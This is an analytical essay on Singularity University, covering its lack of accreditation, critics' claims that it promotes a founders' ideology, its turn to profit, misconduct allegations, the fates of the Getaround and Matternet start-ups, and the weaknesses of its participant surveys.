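The deal with the Singularity Institute settled who could use the first word of the school's name. Critics have objected more to the second.

### Accreditation and the word "university"

Independent agencies accredit American universities. They send academics from other institutions to examine the teaching, staff and finances, and repeat the review every few years. WSCUC, the regional agency for California, accredits Stanford, Berkeley and UCLA, according to University of the People's *UoPeople DEAC Accredition Transition FAQ*. Unusual schools can be accredited too, such as University of the People, which teaches entirely online and has WSCUC's accreditation.

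Singularity University has no accreditation, and hardly needs it for what it sells. Accreditation mainly helps employers and other universities decide whether to trust a degree, and the company doesn't grant degrees. Singularity University's *Does Singularity offer degrees and accreditation?* says that its programmes "complement formal, for-credit curricula" and that anyone who wants academic credit must negotiate with their own university. Executives who finish the course get a certificate of completion and a transcript of their results. The sample agenda includes no examination, so it isn't clear what those results are.

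The company has not hidden any of this, but it hasn't made it prominent. In *La Singularity University*, a master's thesis at the Sorbonne, Boët (2019) found the notice "SU is not a degree granting institution" in small letters at the bottom of the home page.

Universities also do research, which specialists review before a journal publishes it. Singularity University mostly finds people who already know a subject and asks them to explain it. Hagel and Brown (2013), in *When the professor works at Google*, thought this might be the future of higher education. Each of the school's 12 tracks had a chair and advisers, all part-time, who reviewed every lecture every few months. In some tracks, up to 85 per cent of the curriculum changed in a year. The school brought in 160 guest lecturers annually and replaced 40 per cent of them each year. Nobody had tenure, and most lecturers came straight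 from working on the technologies they described.

Changing lectures every few months is an advantage in a course on what companies are building this year, and a university committee would struggle to keep up. But these lectures get little criticism from other specialists, and by the time a forecast in one turns out wrong, the lecture has probably been replaced. Hagel and Brown also noted that the school chose experts who could excite non-experts, which is a sensible way to pick speakers but doesn't show whether they are right.

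Salim Ismail, the school's first executive director, often told audiences that it was not a university and not really about the singularity, according to *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (Danaylov, 2015). Critics who say the same are right, and hardly anyone disputes it. The closest equivalent is executive education at a business school, where managers also pay large sums for a few days of talks and a certificate, but a business school has a research faculty to support the talks.

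### Does it promote its founders' outlook?

Some critics suspected from the start that the school existed to make its founders' beliefs respectable. Nicholas Carr made fun of the secrecy around the founding meeting and thought the group photograph looked like "the New Age wing of the military-industrial complex". In *A crash course in emerging technologies*, Gelles (2009) called the school a "pseudo-academic institution" that some well-connected futurists were creating to "legitimise their most extreme thinking". Gelles was writing in April 2009, two months before the first class arrived, so both writers could judge only the founders and their plans.

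Margarita Boenig-Liptsin and J. Benjamin Hurlbut studied the school once it was running. Their chapter appears in *Perfecting Human Futures* (2016), edited by Hurlbut and Tirosh-Samuelson, a collection about how people imagine the technological future and what this reveals about their values. The chapter draws on work by Charles Taylor and Sheila Jasanoff about "imaginaries", which are shared pictures of how society is or could be that people build institutions around. Its sources include press reports on the Glowing Plant, a 2013 crowdfunding campaign for plants that glow in the dark.

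"Technologies of Transcendence at Singularity University" reports that people inside and outside the school agreed that it was neither about the Singularity nor a university. It was not specifically for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, and it did not teach transhumanism as such. The chapter's title suggests that the authors still saw some of the transhumanists' hope there. This kind of study is good for describing what an institution stands for, but not for measuring how many students came away believing it.

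A participant made a similar point in reply to an essay in The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society. The essayist had accused transhumanists of rooting for the destruction of mankind. The participant answered that most people at the school were not transhumanists and had come for the free-thinking company. The essayist was not entirely convinced and suspected that a group united by faith in technological progress might look more diverse to its members than to an outsider.

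The essayist's better argument was historical. In the 1970s the Club of Rome and the biologist Paul Ehrlich also urged people to think exponentially, but they had population and pollution in mind, and they concluded that modern civilisation was going to destroy itself. The same arithmetic now supports the opposite conclusion. The curve alone can't show whether a doubling is good news, because that depends on what is doubling and what it runs into.

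*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) takes a darker view, interpreting the school as an attempt to hasten the singularity by getting companies, from start-ups to Coca-Cola, to adopt exponential technologies sooner. The executives mostly come for business ideas and contacts, which is hard to reconcile with this interpretation, although faster adoption could hasten the singularity whatever they intend.

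The paper also lists seven corporate founders: Google, ePlanet, Genentech, Autodesk, Cisco, Nokia and Kauffman, a foundation that promotes entrepreneurship. Five of them sold the kinds of technology the school taught about. If companies that sell new technology help pay for a school, its staff have little incentive to dwell on cases where a cautious executive was right to wait, though this doesn't prove that the sponsors shaped any lecture.

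Boët analysed the text and pictures on the company's website in 2019 and found that they tended to raise a worry and then offer a remedy. In its pitch for a corporate course, the company warned that top brands were "in danger of becoming irrelevant—or simply disappearing". Elsewhere it promised the "mindset" that would get customers through. Boët borrows a comparison from the philosopher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who likened people who talk this way about the singularity to firemen who start fires to be seen putting them out. He argues that the word "university" makes this worse, because the public expects a university's knowledge to be neutral and scientific, and the company uses that trust to spread an ideology.

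A lot of advertising starts by worrying people, and a website is a poor guide to what lecturers say in class. Still, Boët is right that the name is part of the marketing.

The school promotes an outlook, but a tamer one than Gelles expected. On the latest sample agenda, only one session in about two dozen mentions merging minds with machines, and it also has participants consider the consequences. A more common message is that technology is improving faster than people think, and that leaders who adopt it early can make money and solve the world's problems at the same time. An executive could accept the claim about technology and doubt the one about leaders, but the course doesn't seem designed to encourage that.

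### Did profit come first?

Vivek Wadhwa, who ran the faculty until 2013, complained to Bloomberg Businessweek in 2018 that the school had put profit ahead of its purpose. Some alumni felt the same. Wadhwa had seen the school before and after it decided to become a for-profit company.

Danaylov had made the complaint more rudely in 2015, at a meetup the school had organised in the Netherlands. He summed up its business model as "Create scarcity to sell abundance", a dig at Diamandis's book *Abundance*. He said the school had not released hundreds of lecture videos because some faculty feared nobody would pay for the courses after watching them. MIT, Stanford and Harvard, meanwhile, were putting courses online for free. He also said the price of a corporate event had risen from about $100,000 to between $250,000 and $500,000.

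His most interesting objection was that the school took a 5 per cent stake in start-ups, which favoured projects that could become companies. Wikipedia and the World Wide Web, he pointed out, would have failed on those terms. Boët, citing *Wired*, gives the company's side. As a non-profit, the school had trained entrepreneurs who then founded their companies elsewhere, and the new legal form let it ask for shares in return for its help.

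Danaylov is not a neutral witness, since he runs his own blog and podcast on the same subjects and told the audience that he had once hoped to write for Singularity Hub, the school's news site. The site is free to read, which slightly weakens his picture of a closed garden. He also guessed that the owners were preparing the company for sale, most likely to Google, but 11 years later no such sale has happened. Nail phoned him within two days and said that some of his points were good and some were bad, but did not say which.

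Nail's general answer to such critics was that lasting impact needs a sustainable business. He had a point, since a summer school that ran out of money would have helped nobody. But his argument holds only if the business then pays for the impact, and the company's plans for the money it raised in 2018 did not include the suspended summer course.

In its current account of its history, Singularity University says its mission "has not changed" since the launch. But on the Executive Program's page, it describes its aim as delivering "business and societal value", whereas the 2009 launch announcement referred to humanity's grand challenges. Executives may do some good with what they learn. Wadhwa seems to be right about what happened, and Nail may be right that the realistic alternative was to close.

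### The misconduct findings

Bloomberg Businessweek's 2018 article also reported a proven case of theft from the organisation by an early employee. It reported an allegation that a teacher at the school had sexually harassed a student, and allegations of discrimination, but did not present these as established facts.

Nail replied for the company in general terms, writing that it did not and would not tolerate any form of discrimination or impropriety, and that outside audits had "confirmed repeatedly" that its employment practices were consistent and compliant. He objected that many of the accusations concerned "a predecessor organization" and people who had not been involved in the present company.

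The statement neither admits nor specifically denies any of the allegations. The audits may be good evidence of how the company treated its staff, but Nail did not name the auditors, and an audit of employment practices would not normally cover how teachers treat students. The distinction between the two organisations is also weaker than it sounds, because the company kept the school's name, courses and chief executive (Nail), and Diamandis chaired the board until the week of the article.

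An employee can steal from a well-run organisation, especially a young one, and nobody can fairly settle the other accusations from a magazine article and a press statement. But the episode does show that the company answered serious accusations mainly by pointing out that they were old.

The trouble continued after the arrival of new investors and a new chairman. In early 2021, despite a local stay-at-home order, Diamandis led a conference in southern California run by a group that the company owned. Most people there went without masks, and MIT Technology Review reported that Covid-19 spread among those attending.

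### What became of the start-ups

The school's best evidence of impact is the companies its students founded, and the two best known have had very different fortunes.

Getaround grew out of the car-rental project in the first class and became a sizeable business, but in February 2025 Getaround (2025) announced that it would wind down all its American operations. Its chief executive blamed "an ongoing lack of liquidity", according to the San Francisco site Broke-Ass Stuart, which reported severance costs of $1.5 million to $2 million for the American staff. The company kept operating in France, Germany, Spain, Austria, Belgium and the United Kingdom. Levy Fleets (2026), a rival that sells software to Getaround's former car owners in America, also lists it as active in six European markets. Much of the surviving business came from Drivy, a French competitor that Getaround bought in 2019, rather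 than from what the students built.

Matternet has done better. A team at the school started it in 2011 to deliver goods by drone in developing countries without good roads. The company says it was the first allowed to fly commercial deliveries over Swiss cities beyond the operator's sight, and the first drone delivery company to get full certification from the American aviation regulator for both its aircraft's design and production.

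In April 2026 Matternet (2026) announced a partnership with SoftBank Robotics America. McNabb (2026) reports in *Matternet Drone Delivery Raises $33M and Goes Public in Reverse Merger* that the company raised about $33 million the next month and went public through a reverse merger. In a reverse merger, a private company combines with one that already files public accounts, which avoids an ordinary share offering.

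Matternet's chief executive, Andreas Raptopoulos, told Food On Demand that after nearly 15 years the company was in a position to grow significantly. Getting this far is an engineering achievement, but Matternet's customers are now hospitals, shops and restaurants, mostly in America and Europe, where there are plenty of roads.

Neither company is anywhere near improving a billion lives, which was the standard the school set for its projects. Danaylov calculated that if the number of people helped doubled every year and reached a billion in the tenth, it would have to pass 125 million in the seventh year and 250 million in the eighth. He could not find one grand challenge on which the school had made a measurable difference by 2015. Nail admitted in 2018 that the billion-person goal was still far off.

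It is also hard to know how much credit the school deserves for either company. It accepted only a small fraction of its applicants, and the people it picked were unusually likely to start companies anyway. Without it, Getaround's founders might never have met, but they might still have founded a different company and done just as well.

### What the surveys can show

For the Executive Program, the company relies on what participants say. It reports that 92 per cent of attendees felt the course had helped their personal or professional development, and that 80 per cent were able to apply what they learned in their organisation.

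It gives no sample size, response rate or date for either figure. If 30 people in a class of 100 answered the survey, 92 per cent would be 28 people, and you would know nothing about the other 70, who may have been less keen to reply because they were less impressed. The questions are also easy to answer favourably. Five days of talks and dinners with interesting people would have some positive impact on most of us, and a manager can apply an idea at work even if it is a bad one.

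Even a perfect response rate would not show what effect the course had. The participants, or their employers, chose to pay for it, which suggests they were already interested in new technology and had the authority to act on that interest. Many would have tried AI in their companies that year anyway. People who paid a lot for something also tend to want to believe it was worth the money.

The company claims that more than 15,000 people have been through the Executive Program. At today's limit of 120 people per class, that would take 125 full classes, or more than seven a year since 2009, and the early classes were much smaller. The company has announced only two for 2027. It may have run far more classes in its busiest years, or the total may include shorter courses and courses for single companies.

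Academic work on the school doesn't show what its courses achieve. Boët studied a website, and Boenig-Liptsin and Hurlbut studied a vision of the future. To find out, somebody would have to compare participants with similar people who did not attend. The summer school was well suited to this, because it turned away more than a thousand applicants in its first year alone. A researcher could have followed those who narrowly missed a place and counted how many of them also started companies.
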